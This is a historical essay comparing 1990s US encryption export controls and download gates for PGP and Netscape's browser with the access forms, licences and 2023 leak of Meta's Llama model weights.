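# Citizenship checks on 1990s encryption downloads as a precedent for gated AI model weights

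## Encryption export law and MIT's download check for PGP, 1994–1996

For most of the 1990s, United States law classed strong encryption software as a munition, and anyone who sent it abroad without a licence risked prosecution. Software was moving from floppy disks to the internet, where a server sends a file to anyone who requests it. American distributors who wanted to offer encryption online therefore added a download gate, a step that a person must complete before the server sends the file. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set one up in 1994 for the email encryption program PGP, and the browser company Netscape followed in 1996. Both relied heavily on self-attestation, in which downloaders stated their citizenship, location or intended use without being asked for documents. Companies such as Meta now use similar forms for AI model weights, the learned numbers that make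 up a trained model, and a US order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two AI models. How far the 1990s checks serve as a precedent depends on how they worked and where they failed to keep software from going abroad.

### PGP and the munitions list

PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) encrypts messages and files so that only the intended recipient can read them, and lets senders sign messages so that recipients can check who wrote them. It uses public-key cryptography. Each user publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to that user, and keeps a second key secret to decrypt them. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP free of charge in 1991. According to *Zimmermann statement on PGP 2.6* (Zimmermann, 1994), it had become the de facto world standard for encrypting email by 1994.

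Until 30 December 1996, the State Department controlled exports of most strong encryption, including PGP, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The regulations' US Munitions List included software with the "capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". According to *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of the National Research Council's study of cryptography policy, each export needed a specific decision from the department's Office of Defense Trade Controls, the office had no deadline, and no court could review its decision. Mass-market software with 40-bit keys was exempt, but PGP encrypted messages with 128-bit keys.

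The government treated encryption programs like weapons because strong encryption stopped American intelligence agencies from reading foreign communications. After talking to senior officials, the council's committee concluded that the controls served to delay the spread of strong cryptography and to let the government watch and influence what companies built. The goal of delay matters when judging the download checks, because senior intelligence officials already accepted that they would be able to read less foreign traffic in the long run.

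The State Department explained its reasoning in a dispute over Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*. In March 1994 the State Department (1994) ruled that the printed book was in the public domain and outside its control. Two months later, a second State Department ruling (1994) found that a disk of source code to go with the book was a defense article and required an export licence. The engineer Philip Karn appealed. In rejecting the appeal, the State Department (1995) said it controlled the disk "because it can function to encrypt communications", and not for any information on it. On that view, source code on a disk is nearly a working machine because a user can compile it with little effort, whereas the same code in print only describes one. By this reasoning, PGP was subject to export control as soon as it became a file.

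### How a download could count as an export

Mailing a disk to a foreign address was plainly an export. It was harder to say who had exported a file on an American server if one person uploaded it and a foreigner downloaded it a month later. The National Research Council looked for a formal document that answered this question and found none.

On 11 March 1994, Clyde Bryant of the Office of Defense Trade Controls wrote to a private lawyer, Daniel Appelman. His letter appeared to allow encryption software on an American server if the server accepted connections only from computers in the United States and Canada. It also appeared to allow the software if the operator kept it in a directory whose name changed every few minutes, and displayed the current name in a public file with a notice restricting use to those two countries. The letter offered little protection, because under ITAR an advisory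 opinion did not bind the State Department, even towards the person who had asked for it.

The citizenship question came from a different part of the regulations than Bryant's two conditions. In May 1994, a member of the cypherpunks mailing list, a forum for cryptographers and privacy activists, asked why illegal immigrants living in the United States should be unable to get PGP. Perry (1994) replied in *Re: MIT has released PGP* that giving technical information on munitions to an alien inside the country apparently counted as export too. This rule may not have covered PGP, because it dealt with technical data, and the department told Karn in a letter a year later that encryption software was not technical data. But a university lawyer in 1994 did not have that letter, and asking about citizenship took little effort.

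Copies of PGP turned up abroad soon after its 1991 release, and in 1993 federal investigators opened a criminal investigation of its author, Zimmermann, for possible illegal export. The investigation of those earlier copies continued through the first twenty months of MIT's download check, until prosecutors dropped it in January 1996 without bringing charges. As a result, no court ever decided whether making a program available online amounts to exporting it. *NRC crypto breifing* (Decius, 1996) records an audience member at a November 1996 talk on the council's study complaining of the State Department's "GROSS FAILURE" to prosecute.

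### The gate, step by step

MIT became the distributor because PGP used RSA encryption, which was patented in the United States, and fear of infringement had kept many American users and institutions away from earlier versions. RSA Data Security, which licensed the patents, offered a free toolkit called RSAREF, licensed for non-commercial use. *Questions and Answers about MIT's Release of PGP 2.6* (Abelson, Schiller and colleagues, 1994) explains that MIT built its versions of PGP on RSAREF to remove the patent problem.

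MIT announced the first of these versions, PGP 2.5, on 5 May 1994. Finney (1994) passed the announcement on to the cypherpunks in *Text of MIT PGP Announcement*. It limited distribution to users within the United States and referred questions about export to the State Department. A test release followed on 9 May, and version 2.6 on 24 May.

Johnson (1994), in *Where to get PGP (correction on PGP 2.6ui)*, gave instructions for fetching version 2.6 that amount to five steps:

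1. Read MIT's licence and the RSAREF licence, both on open display, and agree to them.
2. Connect to the machine net-dist.mit.edu by telnet, a program for typing commands on a distant computer, and log in under the name "getpgp".
3. Answer the questions on the screen.
4. Write down the name of the hidden directory that the server then displays.
5. Disconnect, quickly, and fetch the files from that directory by FTP, the standard file-transfer program of the time.

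The last step had to be done quickly because the name soon expired, and people who were too slow had to answer the questions again. MIT let anyone download the manual and the description of PGP's message format.

The arrangement resembles Bryant's second condition, except that MIT used a questionnaire and Bryant had described a public notice. Zimmermann wrote that other FTP sites already used the same restrictions for RSA Data Security's software and for Kerberos, a system for checking the identity of users on a network. Several sites that carried PGP had their own variants. On Johnson's servers, the path to the file began with a directory named "I_will_not_export", so users typed something close to a promise not to export the software.

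Richard (1994), in *Re: MIT has released PGP 2.6*, posted a transcript of MIT's download session for version 2.6. It shows four questions, each requiring a typed "yes" or "no". The first asked whether the user was "a citizen or national of the United States" or had been "lawfully admitted for permanent residence". The second asked whether the user agreed "not to export PGP 2.6", or the parts of RSAREF inside it, in violation of the export control laws. The third asked whether the user agreed to the RSAREF licence. The last was "Will you use PGP 2.6 solely for non-commercial purposes?"

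MIT asked users whether they were citizens or permanent residents and whether they would obey the law, but not where they were. An American in Paris could truthfully answer yes to the first question, and would have had to work out from the second that the download itself might be an offence. A French student in Boston without a green card had to answer no to the first question, even though the file would never have left Massachusetts.

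The earliest account differs from this transcript. *Where to get PGP 2.3, 2.3a, 2.4 and 2.5* (Johnson, 1994), dated 10 May, the day after the test release, mentions only a request to accept the RSAREF licence. Johnson may have left out the export questions, but more likely MIT added some of them for version 2.6, since Richard, who had evidently been through the download check for 2.5 as well, remarked that "This time there are 4." Either way, even a user who accepted only the licence had accepted an export rule, because RSA Data Security's terms for the toolkit already forbade sending it outside the United States and Canada, or giving it to anyone who was neither a citizen of those countries nor a green-card holder.

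MIT later added conditions on location. In June 1994 Canadians could not get PGP from MIT, although encryption products for use within Canada did not generally need a licence; Abelson and colleagues said they were still taking advice. By March 1996 MIT had a separate Canadian form for PGPfone, Zimmermann's program for encrypted telephone calls. *PGPfone Distribution Authorization Form for Canada* (Schiller, 1996) required recipients to be Canadian citizens obtaining the software for use in Canada or for return to the United States. MIT's PGP page in September 1996 offered PGP only to US citizens in the United States and Canadian citizens in Canada. Read literally, this excluded the permanent residents whom the 1994 questions had allowed, though the page's one-line summary may have been stricter than the form itself.

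### The address check

A typed yes is easy to fake, and at some point MIT added an address check that did not depend on the user's word. This automatic test used the name or address of the requesting computer to infer its location. None of the 1994 instructions include it, but by January 1996 it was causing enough trouble that Jeffrey Schiller, MIT's network manager, described it in public.

According to *Re: Why can't I get PGP from MIT* (Schiller, 1996), MIT's server checked each request by looking up the name that belonged to the computer's numerical internet address, a procedure called reverse DNS. If it found no name, it refused the request. If it found one, the name had to end in .edu, .com, .mil, .gov, .us or .ca. Any other computer got through only if Schiller had put it on a list of exceptions, and users still had to answer the questions.

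Most of these endings identify the kind of organisation that owns a computer, not the country it is in. Schiller was replying to Laszlo Vecsey, who had run into difficulty when connecting from internexus.net, a host in New Jersey. Neither .net nor .org was on the accepted list, so the server turned away everyone at those addresses until somebody wrote in to ask for an exception. Schiller, who looked after the site in his "all too rare spare time", was getting roughly 20 such messages a day, not counting the people who gave up or went elsewhere. Each exception had to be added to two lists in different formats. For users whose machines had no registered name, the only remedy was to email them a copy personally, which Schiller was too busy to do.

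The same rule could also have admitted people it was meant to keep out, although no one seems to have documented a case. A .com name could belong to a machine outside the United States. A company's Frankfurt office would have passed if all the company's computers had .com names, and so would a wholly foreign firm that had registered one. The questions were then the only remaining check. A foreign student using an .edu machine at an American university would also have passed. Schiller knew the rule was crude and was considering a replacement that would trace the route each request took to MIT.

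### Did the government approve it?

The State Department had a clear interest in whether this was good enough. What it told people is another matter, and the accounts conflict.

Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, asked the Office of Defense Trade Controls whether it had approved MIT's system. The person answering questions about encryption there was on loan from the National Security Agency, the government's code-breaking service. Junger reported in *Re: Netscape download requirements* in July 1996 that she denied the office had either approved or disapproved the system. He gathered that people at MIT might have spoken to someone informally.

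Netscape heard something different that same month, while negotiating over its own download check. Jeff Weinstein (1996), in *Re: Netscape download requirements*, wrote that the department had told the company that MIT and others had permission under an "old policy", and that a new policy, still unfinished, was about to replace it. A colleague, Tom Weinstein (1996), added in *Re: Netscape* that MIT "reportedly has a letter" and that the department would not give Netscape a similar one.

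Nobody in these exchanges had seen such a letter. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, had already wondered in October 1995 whether the clearance was only verbal. In *Re: CJR returned to sender* (Froomkin 1995), he asked MIT to publish exactly how its system worked and what assurances it had received, with names and dates, so that others who could not get a clear answer would have something to use in court.

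An informal assurance to MIT, perhaps by telephone, would reconcile most of these accounts. One official could accurately tell Junger that the office had issued no decision, while another, explaining to Netscape why it could not simply copy MIT, might describe the same conversation as permission. This is a guess, but it fits what the office did in the Bryant letter and would explain why the people involved remembered a permission they could not produce. Such an assurance would have given MIT little protection, since even a written opinion did not bind the department.

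The department also seems to have been uneasy with MIT. Hal Abelson, an MIT computer scientist who had helped organise the PGP release, described a contract negotiation with Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, in *MIT harassed over publication of PGP book* (Abelson, July 1996). Sandia had asked for the right to review any publications from research it sponsored at MIT before they appeared. When MIT's contract staff queried this, a Sandia lawyer told them that the State Department was concerned about MIT's lack of procedures for monitoring export-controlled material. This account is third-hand, and Abelson took the complaint to be about a printed edition of PGP's source code rather than the download site. MIT Press had written to the department before publishing that book but never received a reply.

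A commentator on the National Research Council's study observed in *New US national crypto policy study released* that few companies wanted to follow MIT's example because nobody in government could offer written criteria for doing it safely.

### The leaks of 1994

PGP 2.5 came out on 9 May and 2.6 on 24 May. On 8 June, Shostack (1994), in *Re: your mail*, directed someone who wanted another source for the program to a University of Milan server that had both. Version 2.5 had therefore got abroad within thirty days and 2.6, it seems, within fifteen. The second figure is somewhat uncertain because the server also carried 2.6ui, which a British programmer had built on older code from outside the United States. Shostack noted several variants of each version number and wished for a file explaining the suffixes.

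By August 1994 there was no longer any doubt that MIT's PGP 2.6 was available abroad. Johnson (1994), in *Where to get the latest PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) FAQ*, stated that it was on some of the same foreign sites as the British version, "In spite of the best efforts of MIT", and named a server at Oxford that held it. On 21 August Winter (1994), in *PGP 2.6 available on magazine cover*, reported from England that the September issue of *PC Answers* had PGP 2.6 on its cover disk. It was the version with no suffix, and the disk included the MIT and RSA licences.

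How the files crossed the border is unknown. Someone abroad may have lied on the questionnaire. An American may have answered truthfully, downloaded the program and passed it on. Or a foreigner may have taken it from another American site, since Johnson had also seen it spreading over FidoNet, a network of dial-up bulletin boards. MIT's check could at best have stopped the first of these. According to the National Research Council, a single copy taken abroad could be reproduced an unlimited number of times. Each reproduction became a mirror, a copy on another server with no questionnaire.

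The MIT versions that leaked abroad were updates to a program already available there, so a foreigner turned away by MIT's download check missed some bug fixes. Johnson's list of 10 May, compiled before either MIT version had time to spread, included the results of a search of public servers, which found earlier PGP releases in Austria, Australia, Switzerland and all over Germany, some with file dates from December 1992. Version 2.3a had come out of New Zealand. The main attraction of the MIT versions was that Americans could use them without infringing a patent, which was not in force abroad. MIT also published the new message format so that foreign programmers could make their own compatible version without anyone exporting code, and a compatible British version appeared within days.

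This makes the episode a poor test of whether a gate can keep foreigners from getting something they do not already have. It also does not prove that export controls as a whole achieved nothing. The National Research Council thought the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad, chiefly by keeping it out of mainstream American products. The Council was less worried about free programs from the internet, because they were less convenient and had little support, and corporate customers were unlikely to rely on them.

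Eric Hughes, who maintained the cypherpunks' file server, only asked foreigners not to take the encryption software. In his notice *NOT FOR EXPORT*, he conceded that the request had no effect on distribution beyond "a small inconvenience" to people outside the United States and Canada. A copy of the notice is on a server in Finland. MIT kept its download check, and in September 1996, two years after the cover disk, it was still telling foreigners that they could not have PGP.

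## Netscape's identity form and the federal download rule, 1996–2000

Netscape made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s in two versions. The export version encrypted connections to websites with 40-bit keys, and Netscape could supply it almost anywhere. The US-only version used 128-bit keys, and Netscape could supply it only in the United States and Canada. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are about 3 × 10^26 times as many 128-bit keys as 40-bit keys.

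In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, decrypted a message encrypted with the export version by trying keys until one worked. According to Netscape (1996), the search used 120 workstations and two supercomputers for eight days. The same machines would need about seven trillion trillion years to try every 128-bit key. Netscape pointed out that Doligez had read only one message, and asked its customers to lobby against the export controls.

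### Why Netscape held back the download

In 1995, Americans could buy the US-only version of Netscape's browser but could not download it. That September, a flaw became public in how the browser generated random numbers for its keys. Netscape put the repaired export version online, but American customers with the stronger US-only version had to ask for a replacement by post.

Jeff Weinstein, a Netscape engineer, told the cypherpunks that month that the company had sent the State Department a plan for checking downloaders. He thought it validated them more thoroughly than the checks at MIT and elsewhere, but the department had so far refused to approve it in writing. MIT's example did not reassure Netscape's lawyers, because prosecutors might leave a university alone and still go after a famous company. In November Weinstein reported that the lawyers had advised that Netscape executives could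 go to jail for putting the 128-bit browser on an "export controlled" server. Sameer Parekh, who ran a small internet company, had copied RSA Data Security's download check without asking anyone. Weinstein wanted the same result but said he could not tell James Barksdale, Netscape's chief executive, to go to jail over it.

Netscape received written permission to offer the download in July 1996. Tech Monitor reported that the permission followed months of negotiation, and that officials had worried that people overseas, possibly including terrorist groups, would download the stronger browser. The download was available by the afternoon of 15 July, when Parekh congratulated Weinstein and added, "Glad the lawyers don't think Barksdale is going to jail anymore."

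### The form

Netscape's download gate required users to give their name, postal address, email address and telephone number, which was more than MIT's had asked for. When a user asked why, since MIT only wanted a promise to obey the law, Weinstein explained that Netscape had agreed to collect and keep the information in case law enforcement needed it for an investigation. The State Department's approval was temporary, pending a new policy, and depended on Netscape keeping these records.

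In a notice near the submit button, Netscape warned that it logged all submissions and that "Misrepresentation or omission of facts" fell under ITAR. A false answer could therefore be an offence even if no export followed. Netscape promised to release the data only in response to lawful government requests. Weinstein added that the company would challenge a court order for the whole list as too broad.

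The server also checked the answers automatically. Weinstein said it compared addresses with databases on Netscape's own machines, so that no outside firm would learn who had asked for the browser. These were the postal addresses that users typed, not the computer addresses that MIT checked.

Two Americans who were entitled to the browser entered incorrect details, and the test detected only one of the errors. Adam Shostack, who did not want to give his unlisted telephone number, entered an address that was ten years out of date, and the server accepted it. Peter Junger, the Ohio law professor who had asked about MIT's system, entered his Cleveland address but mistyped his area code as 212, which is New York's. The server refused him, then let him through when he corrected the code to 216.

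The software apparently checked whether the details were consistent with one another. It could not check whether they belonged to the person typing, so anyone abroad with an American telephone directory could probably have filled in the form. It could also reject honest answers because, as Junger observed, some people live in one city and have their telephone in another.

The log would have been more useful if investigators could match a leaked copy to the person who had downloaded it. The engineer Philip Karn suspected that Netscape was marking each copy for this purpose, perhaps at the government's request. In *Netscape download* (1996), Karn published digital fingerprints of three files he had downloaded. If other people's copies had the same fingerprints, the files were identical and a leaked copy could not be traced to a particular person. The log would then have shown only who had received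 the browser, which was soon a very large number of people.

### Five days

Someone had put the browser on foreign servers within about five days, whereas PGP 2.6 had taken about two weeks to get from MIT to Milan. Replying to Junger's message of 18 July, a cypherpunk known as Lucky Green wrote that the US-only version was already on "the usual free-world FTP sites" and suggested that Junger get his next copy there. By 20 July someone on the list had suggested that Netscape was probably applauding the "brave exporters" in secret. Tom Weinstein, Jeff's colleague, answered that the company was afraid of losing its permission.

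Jeff Weinstein had some sympathy for the people who sent Netscape's US-only version abroad, but expected that Netscape would have to ask hacktic, a Dutch server, and other mirrors to remove their copies. He also wondered why they had waited, since shops had been selling that version for about a year and anyone could have bought a copy for $50 to make the same point.

Shops sold the 128-bit browser without checking citizenship, so a tourist could have bought a copy and taken it home. In October, *Netscape does the right thing* (Robichaux, 1996) described a $49 computer book that came with the browser on a CD and had a small yellow "NOT FOR EXPORT" tag on the back cover. According to a discussion that Weinstein joined that month, the software chain Egghead sold the browser for $29 without asking to see a passport.

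Once somebody had downloaded a copy, it could also spread within the United States. *Netscape 3.0b5a US-ONLY & Netscape Gold 3.0b5a available in outland* (Floyd, 1996) announced on 20 July that the US-only browser was available on MIT's campus computer system. It warned that exporting the program might be illegal, but users could start the browser with two short commands, without filling in a form or answering a question about citizenship.

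Microsoft introduced its own download check on 13 August. To download the 128-bit version of Internet Explorer 3.0, users had to complete an "online affidavit", and Microsoft would check that the request came from within the United States (Microsoft, 1996). This combination of self-attestation and an address check may have been too strict for some of the people it was meant to serve. Lou Zirko, an American who downloaded the final version of Netscape's browser on 17 August, wrote that he had failed to get the "other guys'" 128-bit version, presumably Microsoft's, and had not met anyone who had succeeded.

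David Sternlight, who often defended the government on the cypherpunks list, thought such leaks proved little. He expected the browser to get abroad but argued that leaked copies would stay out of the mass market. He thought the safeguards were meant for "the mass of overseas users, not the odd clever hacker and his friends." By that reasoning, how soon the first leak came matters much less than which browser most foreigners kept using.

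### The Commerce Department's rule

On 30 December 1996 control of civilian encryption moved from the State Department to the Commerce Department, whose Export Administration Regulations (EAR) replaced ITAR for this purpose. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) amended section 734.2(b)(9) of the EAR, which finally gave a written answer to the question that MIT and Netscape had struggled with.

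Under this section, putting controlled encryption software on a server that people abroad could reach counted as an export, unless the operator took "precautions adequate to prevent unauthorized transfer". The precautions had to include three measures:

1. The system checks the address of every computer that requests the file and verifies that it is in the United States.
2. The system notifies the recipient that the software is subject to export controls and that exporting it requires a licence.
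3. The recipient affirmatively acknowledges understanding this.

Distributors could instead take other precautions that the bureau had approved in writing. After a period of rumours about telephone calls and missing letters, they now had a published standard, but the rule did not explain how to determine a computer's country from its address.

None of the three measures involves citizenship. Under the general rules of the EAR, releasing software to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export. The bureau exempted controlled encryption software from that provision and defined its export more narrowly, as sending it out of the country or transferring it within the country to an embassy or affiliate of a foreign state. A French student in Boston could now lawfully download PGP but an American in Paris could not, the reverse of the result under MIT's first question in 1994.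 The rule also didn't require documents or a record of names, so Netscape's form went beyond it.

Exporters could send encryption software to Canada without a licence, but the first measure, read literally, would have blocked download requests from there.

The government had also decided in advance that leaks, such as a copy of the 128-bit browser on a Dutch server, would not count as a legal reason to lift the controls. In the executive order behind the rule, President Clinton said that exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad. The order exempted encryption from the usual procedures for relaxing controls on goods already available abroad, and barred courts from reviewing the question of foreign availability.

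Meanwhile, the courts were considering whether computer code was speech. In 1999, a federal appeals court ruled that the licensing of encryption source code violated the First Amendment, but it withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In 2000, another court held in Junger's lawsuit that source code is protected speech, but it did not decide whether the export rules were valid.

### PGP 5.0 on a server and on paper

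The Commerce rule kept the State Department's distinction between books and disks, so the EAR covered source code in electronic form but not the same code in print. The bureau recognized that printed code could be scanned into electronic form, and it reserved the option of controlling printed code that was easy to scan.

In the summer of 1997, MIT offered the finished PGP 5.0 program from a web page that tried to block foreign downloads. According to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*, the MIT version was on a server in the Netherlands by the month after its release, presumably because someone had exported it illegally.

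The lawful route was much slower. In mid-June, Zimmermann's company published the source code in 12 printed volumes totaling about 6,000 pages. Ståle Schumacher, a Norwegian who maintained an international PGP website, and other activists bought the books and took them to Norway to scan. Software then converted the scans back into text, with many small mistakes.

On 24 June Lucky Green passed on a call for proofreaders outside the United States, who would each receive 100 pages. They needed a computer that could run the error-correcting code that went with each page, but not a scanner. Antonomasia (1997), in *Text Formatting in Literary Works*, wrote that about 80 volunteers proofread the text. According to the project's own account, which Financial Cryptography (2008) reprinted, more than 70 people worked a total of more than 1,000 hours. They finished at a hackers' festival in the Dutch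 countryside.

In August the result appeared on the University of Oslo's website. Farber (1997), in *IP*, circulated a *PC Week* report that described it as a perfect copy of the source code and said that nobody had broken American export law. The work had taken two months, and foreigners could already get the program from the Dutch mirror.

They went to this trouble because the illegal copy was of little use to anyone who wanted to obey the law. A company could install the Norwegian edition without worrying about where it came from, and programmers could build on it openly. Corporate customers still faced the lack of support that the National Research Council had pointed to.

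### The browser most foreigners had

If Sternlight was right, most people outside North America kept using browsers with weak encryption despite the leaks. No count of these users seems to exist, so the evidence is indirect.

Foreigners could get strong encryption in several ways besides the mirrors. In November 1996 SecureScape Technologies (1996), a firm founded by a programmer in Jerusalem, advertised a product that gave Netscape users strong encryption. It relied on a free library by the Australian programmer Eric Young, so it needed no American encryption code. Another program, Fortify, upgraded a user's existing copy of the export version. Linux Today's *LinuxPR* announced both an edition of Fortify for foreign users of one version of Linux and a 128-bit Netscape browser available only in the United States and Canada.

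Large customers could go to foreign suppliers. *Prepared Testimony of Roberta R. Katz* (Katz, 1996), given to a congressional committee by Netscape's general counsel, describes how this was affecting the company. Deutsche Telekom had wanted Netscape's 128-bit software for a national network of medical records, but would instead have a German company write the software from scratch. Deutsche Bank had turned to a German firm, Brokat, which added stronger encryption on top of Netscape's 40-bit product. A South African company, Thawte, advertised server software with "full 128 bit encryption around the world". Katz expected Netscape to lose at least $40 million in European sales that year. She was lobbying for a bill to relax the controls and had reason to choose a high figure, but the named customers and competitors are harder to dismiss.

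All of these required someone to know that 40-bit keys were weak and act on it, but most people use the browser they are given. At first, foreign customers could lawfully get strong encryption only for particular purposes. In June 1997 Netscape announced that it had permission to export a 128-bit browser, but the browser used its full strength only for connections to certified applications (Netscape, 1997). When the law changed in early 2000, the company was still presenting 128-bit browsers as new to its international users. InternetNews' *Netscape Goes International with Strong-Encryption Browser* noted that customers outside North America had until then been limited to low- and medium-grade versions.

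The controls therefore probably kept the ordinary foreign user's browser weak for several years. The main cause was that Netscape and Microsoft could not ship the strong version abroad, install it on new computers there or translate it for foreign markets. The contribution of the download gates is harder to judge. A free download open to everyone would have seriously undermined the policy. People could still get past the gates with a false address or some knowledge of where to look, but the extra effort may have put off those with no particular interest in encryption.

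Foreign users were worse off. *Secure Internet-based Electronic Commerce*, a paper for people responsible for online security, described the resulting systems as "a target-rich environment for attackers". Some American sites rejected export browsers. According to Katz, the mail-order butcher Omaha Steaks refused to sell to anyone without a 128-bit connection.

The gate also left some Americans with the weaker browser. In August 1998 Netscape still required an address before releasing the 128-bit version. *OT* (1998), a post to a Debian Linux users' mailing list, came from someone who was willing to fill in the form but needed a build that Netscape did not offer through it. Netscape offered that build only with 40-bit encryption, on its open FTP site.

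### What remains of the rule

Netscape relaxed its procedure in 1999, when it offered a small patch that upgraded an existing browser to 128-bit encryption. It had noticed that the government let Microsoft do the same on condition that users lived in the United States or Canada. Michael la Guardia, the product manager, conceded in Computerworld's *Netscape offers added security browser* that anybody in the world could claim to live there. "We can't prevent people from breaking the law," he said, adding that compliance was up to the consumer.

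The government gave up most of the policy a few months later. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect on 14 January 2000, allowed companies to export retail encryption products of any strength to almost every country after a technical review. Seven countries, including Cuba, Iran and North Korea, remained off limits. Distributors of retail products no longer had to screen downloads. The bureau's examples of retail products included encryption software available through "free or anonymous downloads", which MIT and Netscape had spent years trying to prevent. Netscape soon offered its 128-bit browser worldwide in 23 languages.

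Publicly available source code could also be exported freely. A programmer who wanted to post it only had to send the bureau the web address or a copy, which the bureau expected to take five minutes. Posting the code where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to a banned country, even if someone there downloaded it.

The bureau kept a narrower download check, aimed at foreign governments, for products that were neither retail nor public source code, such as specialised business software. Operators had to look for network names or addresses belonging to those governments, such as those ending in ".gov" or ".mil", and recipients had to state that the software was not for government use. A foreign official could get past the address check by using a home connection.

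That check is still in the regulations, though the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), as the agency is now called, has moved it to section 734.17. The November 2024 version of *§ 734.17 Export of encryption source code and object code software* has the same three parts as the 2000 rule, but it now also exempts computers in Australia and the United Kingdom from the address check, along with those in the United States and Canada. Most encryption software that people download is not subject to the check. BIS gives free apps and free mass-market downloads as common examples of encryption items outside the EAR.

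## Access forms and licences for Meta's Llama and other model weights, 2023–2026

Meta began offering the weights of its Llama language models for download in February 2023. At first it took applications only from researchers and a few similar groups, but later it let in almost anyone who completed a form and accepted a licence. Like Netscape's forms, Meta's ask for personal details that the company mostly cannot confirm. However, no American export rule required Meta to ask for them. Meta wrote the conditions as a private contract, so a person who lies on the form risks losing the licence or being sued by Meta, whereas a person who lied to Netscape risked prosecution.

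Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run the model on their own machine, retrain it and pass it on, and the company that released it cannot switch it off. Meta could instead have offered hosted access, keeping the models on its own computers and letting people use them over the internet. A company that hosts its model can cut off a user at any time.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta intended the first model in the series, then spelled LLaMA, for researchers, government officials and members of civil society, who applied through a Google Form. According to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, someone posted a torrent of the model on the forum 4chan on 3 March 2023, about a week after Meta began taking requests. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* places the upload on a Thursday evening, Indian time, which would make it 2 March. Torrent users share pieces of a file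 with one another, so Meta could not have ended the leak by shutting down one server.

Somebody then proposed an edit to LLaMA's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that would put the torrent link next to the link for Meta's application form. The proposal was titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". By 8 March the leak had set off an argument over whether AI companies should publish their research openly, which Guzman (2023) covered in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate*.

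LLaMA is a better test of a download gate than PGP because foreigners already had older copies of PGP before MIT offered its first version, while only Meta and its approved applicants were supposed to have LLaMA's weights. The weights leaked after about a week. Presumably an approved applicant passed them on, though nobody seems to have established who.

In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had chosen them, whether it had sent takedown notices to people distributing copies, and whether it had considered hosted access instead of sharing the weights. The senators accepted that open models help safety research, but thought Meta should have known that LLaMA would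 spread, and described its protections as "seemingly minimal".

The leak could have happened even if Meta had vetted applicants carefully, because it takes only one person to leak a file. If Meta had approved 1,000 applicants, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the weights on, the chance of at least one leak would have been about 63%. More careful vetting lowers the risk from each applicant, but the total risk still grows with every approval.

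### Meta's form and Hugging Face's gate

Meta kept a form when it released Llama 2 in July 2023, this time to businesses and the general public as well. Someone who downloads a Llama model from Meta's website goes through four steps:

1. Enter a legal first and last name, date of birth, email address, country, organisation and job title.
2. Accept the licence and the acceptable use policy for that version of Llama.
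3. Wait for Meta to approve the request.
4. Download the files through a link that expires after a limited time.

Meta warns on its *Request Access to Llama Models* form that applicants who do not give their legal name, date of birth and full organisation name "with all corporate identifiers" may get no models. It does not ask for documents. Applicants need a working email address to receive a reply, but Meta probably just records most of their other answers. It may also compare them with government sanctions lists, since that comparison needs a legal name, a birth date and a full company name.

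The other main route is Hugging Face, the leading website for sharing AI models, where developers can gate any model they upload. Its guide *Gated models* describes two settings. With automatic approval, the default, any logged-in user who agrees to share a username and email address gets the files immediately. With manual approval, the developer accepts or rejects each request, and a rejected user cannot apply again. Developers can add their own questions, such as a menu of countries or a checkbox for agreeing to non-commercial use, but the guide describes no check that the answers are true.

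Developers can also write a program to decide on access requests. Hugging Face gives the example of Meta's first release of Llama 2, for which Meta handled applications on its own website. Approval from the company does not always give access on Hugging Face. In July 2025 Shao reported, in *Meta LLaMA model access granted but still restricted on Hugging Face*, that Meta had approved the request but the files on Hugging Face still would not open. Another user replied that the two approvals were probably independent.

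Approval is usually quick. *Instructions for downloading LLaMA LLM model*, a guide for users of a research project's software, says to expect it in less than 30 minutes for Llama 3.1. Intel's *How to Enable Hugging Face* says to expect an email within one working day. At that speed, people at Meta are unlikely to be reading many of the applications. The number of downloads also suggests this. Miraflow, an AI company's blog, puts Llama downloads at 1.2 billion by early 2026, or about a million a day. That count is second-hand, its date is uncertain, and a single user's software may download the same model many times.

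Some applicants are refused or left waiting. In November 2024 a user of Hugging Face's forum complained in *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending* that several Llama requests had gone unanswered and that Meta's website had failed to process another. In August 2026 hallowheart appealed in *Request for reconsideration of gated model access* against Meta's refusal to grant access to SAM 3, a model that picks out objects in images. The applicant was from the Harbin Institute of Technology in China, a university to which the United States has restricted exports since 2020. Meta gave no public reason, but the affiliation may well have been enough. If so, Meta refused someone who had answered honestly, and might have approved an applicant who named a different university.

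Hugging Face lets the developer of a gated model download a list of everyone who has requested access, with names, email addresses, the time of each request and the decision. This resembles the log that Netscape kept for the police, except that the developer keeps it for its own purposes. The developer can also withdraw a user's access at any time, which prevents further downloads from the gated page but doesn't remove files the user has already downloaded.

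### Who may use Llama

Meta's licence lets most people use Llama free of charge, including for business, with a few exceptions. A company with more than 700 million users must ask Meta for a separate licence. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the count covers monthly active users across a company and its affiliates. Only a few technology companies are that big, so the rule mainly keeps Meta's closest rivals from using Llama for free.

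Llama's acceptable use policy prohibits military, nuclear and espionage uses, along with activities covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US defence export controls that covered PGP itself in the 1990s. Meta releases Llama worldwide and imposes these restrictions on users by contract.

Meta also bans using Llama to operate critical infrastructure. Its FAQ gives the example of an electric company using Llama to help manage a city's power grid. The company could still use Llama for unrelated work. Government agencies and others that want to use Llama for a prohibited purpose can write to Meta, which considers exceptions case by case.

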